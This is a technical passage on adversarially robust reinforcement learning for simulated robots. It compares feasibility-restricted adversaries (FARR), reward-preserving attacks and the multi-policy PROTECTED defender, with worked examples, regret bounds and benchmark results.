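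In tests on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary set two parameters that governed random sideways forces on the robot's torso. To find the feasible settings, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies for each of 121 settings per robot. They compared worst-case returns over the feasible settings at three values of the threshold $\lambda$ per robot. FARR did well throughout, while minimax training consistently failed to learn. Training on random settings, or on settings where the agent fell furthest short of its potential, worked only for some thresholds. Because the minimax baseline had no limit on impossible forces, the tests don't show whether FARR beats minimax training with a sensible limit set by hand.

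FARR gives no guarantee in environments where no policy can earn a return of $\lambda$. It doesn't guarantee $\lambda$ in the others either, because an environment counts as feasible if a policy trained specifically for it can earn $\lambda$. In the three-state example, $\lambda=4$ restricts the adversary to values of $p$ below 0.16 or above 0.84. The best memoryless policy still guarantees a return of only 2.37, because the same policy has to be used in both ranges.

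### Attacks that preserve part of the reward

FARR accepts or rejects a whole environment, whereas the January 2026 paper on reward-preserving attacks adjusts the adversary's strength at each state. The paper's motivating example is a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. The robot can recover from badly corrupted sensor readings in open country, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing impossible, no matter how long the robot trains.

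Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the best return available after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack, and $Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$ the best return available under the worst attack in the full set. A permitted attack must leave some policy able to earn at least

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)+\alpha\,Q_0(s,a).$$

At $\alpha=0$ this allows every attack in the set, and at $\alpha=1$ it allows none that does harm.

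A defender chooses once between two routes. The short one earns 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, and the long one earns 7 and 6. If the adversary can tune its strength exactly, the short route is worth $2+8\alpha$ against a permitted attack and the long one $6+\alpha$, so the defender takes the long route when $\alpha$ is below 4/7. At $\alpha=0.6$ it takes the short route and expects at least 6.8, but an attacker that ignores the restriction can reduce this to 2, when the long route would have guaranteed 6.

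The restriction doesn't help if the set is far too large. If the worst attack reduces every action to the same minimum, the formula ranks the actions exactly as the ordinary MDP does, so the defender's optimal policy is the same as in that MDP. The network still gets a training signal and may learn to tolerate noisy readings, but nothing in training favors a safer route.

For neural policies, a second network estimates the return at different attack strengths. The program finds the largest of 40 candidate strengths that keeps the estimated return above the threshold, then draws the actual strength at random so that it rarely exceeds that value. The estimates are for a slightly older copy of the policy, so even the restricted guarantee is approximate.

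The experiments used HalfCheetah, false observations and three random seeds. After 20 million steps of ordinary training and 30 million under attack, policies with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. Training at one fixed strength produced policies that did well near that strength and worse elsewhere. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, but lower returns than $\alpha=0.6$ under the main gradient attack. The tests used gradient attacks and random noise but no adversary trained by reinforcement learning, so the true worst-case returns are probably lower than those measured.

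### Keeping several policies and choosing during deployment

Liu and colleagues keep the attacker's budget unchanged but no longer require the defender to commit to one policy in advance. Their defender, PROTECTED, stores a few policies and draws one at the start of each episode, favouring those that have earned more reward so far. The goal is low regret, the total shortfall in reward compared with always using the policy that performs best against the attacks that actually occurred.

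The stored policies should be non-dominated, meaning that no mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack. To find a new one, training looks for a policy $\pi$ and an attack $\nu$ that maximise

$$V(\pi,\nu)-\max_{k}V(\pi_k,\nu),$$

where the $\pi_k$ are the policies already stored. This attack isn't the most damaging one. It marks a situation that the existing policies handle badly and a new policy could handle better.

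With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and $H$ steps per episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the selection rule (a standard bandit algorithm) has an expected average regret of at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}+\text{gap}.$$

The gap is the most a policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it against the same attack. For five policies and 1,000 steps, the first term is 201 out of a possible 1,000 after 800 episodes, and reducing it to 10 takes about 320,000 episodes. In practice, the defender found the best stored policy within about 800 episodes.

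This table compares a five-policy version of PROTECTED with WocaR-RL, the strongest earlier method in most of these tests. Each cell gives the return without an attack and the lowest return across four kinds of attack.

| Robot | WocaR-RL | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
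| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under the PA-AD attack, but training took about twice as long as for WocaR-RL. The returns were measured after the defender had time to adapt, so they overstate its performance if the first few hundred episodes matter.

A small set of policies isn't always enough. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies has a gap of at least 1/4, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million policies.

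Low regret protects against the worst case in the long run. The attacks over $T$ episodes are together equivalent to one randomised attack, and some policy earns at least the max-min return against it. However, PROTECTED gives up the guarantee for each individual episode. Losing that guarantee matters little for a video recommender, but it matters a great deal for a robot that could fall off a cliff in a single episode.

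### What an adaptive opponent does with the restrictions

A patient attacker can exploit the defender's adaptation. Suppose the defender in the three-state example stores "always $a_1$" and "always $a_2$", and the attacker leaves $p$ at 0.8 for 1,000 episodes. The defender settles on $a_1$ and earns 3.79 per episode. Then the attacker switches to $p=0$. Even if the defender learned after each episode what both policies would have earned, and followed the one with the higher total, it would need 600 episodes to switch to $a_2$ and would earn nothing during them. Its average over the 1,600 episodes is 2.37, exactly what the coin toss guarantees, so the regret is zero. Liu and colleagues tested changing attacks only by switching PA-AD on and off, regularly or at random.

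An attacker has similar reasons to look for whatever FARR and reward-preserving training leave out. It will save its effort for the bridge, where a full-strength attack does the most harm, and it will prefer infeasible environments if it can create them. Lanier and colleagues justify ignoring infeasible environments when the real environment is known to be feasible, or when the designer doesn't care how the policy behaves once success is impossible. The second condition rarely holds for a heavy robot, because its designer cares whether it fails by stopping or by falling on someone.

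A policy should be trained against the strict worst case among the things a real opponent can do, so a restriction on the training adversary is safe only if it rules out nothing a real opponent could do. A locked cabinet may justify such a restriction, but a rule that 60% of the reward must remain attainable is only a convenience for training, and a real attacker doesn't have to follow it.

But training against a restricted adversary can still produce a better policy, as it did when the policy trained against the milder adversary had higher worst-case returns. A designer can train with whatever restriction works and then test the finished policy against new adversaries with the full budget.
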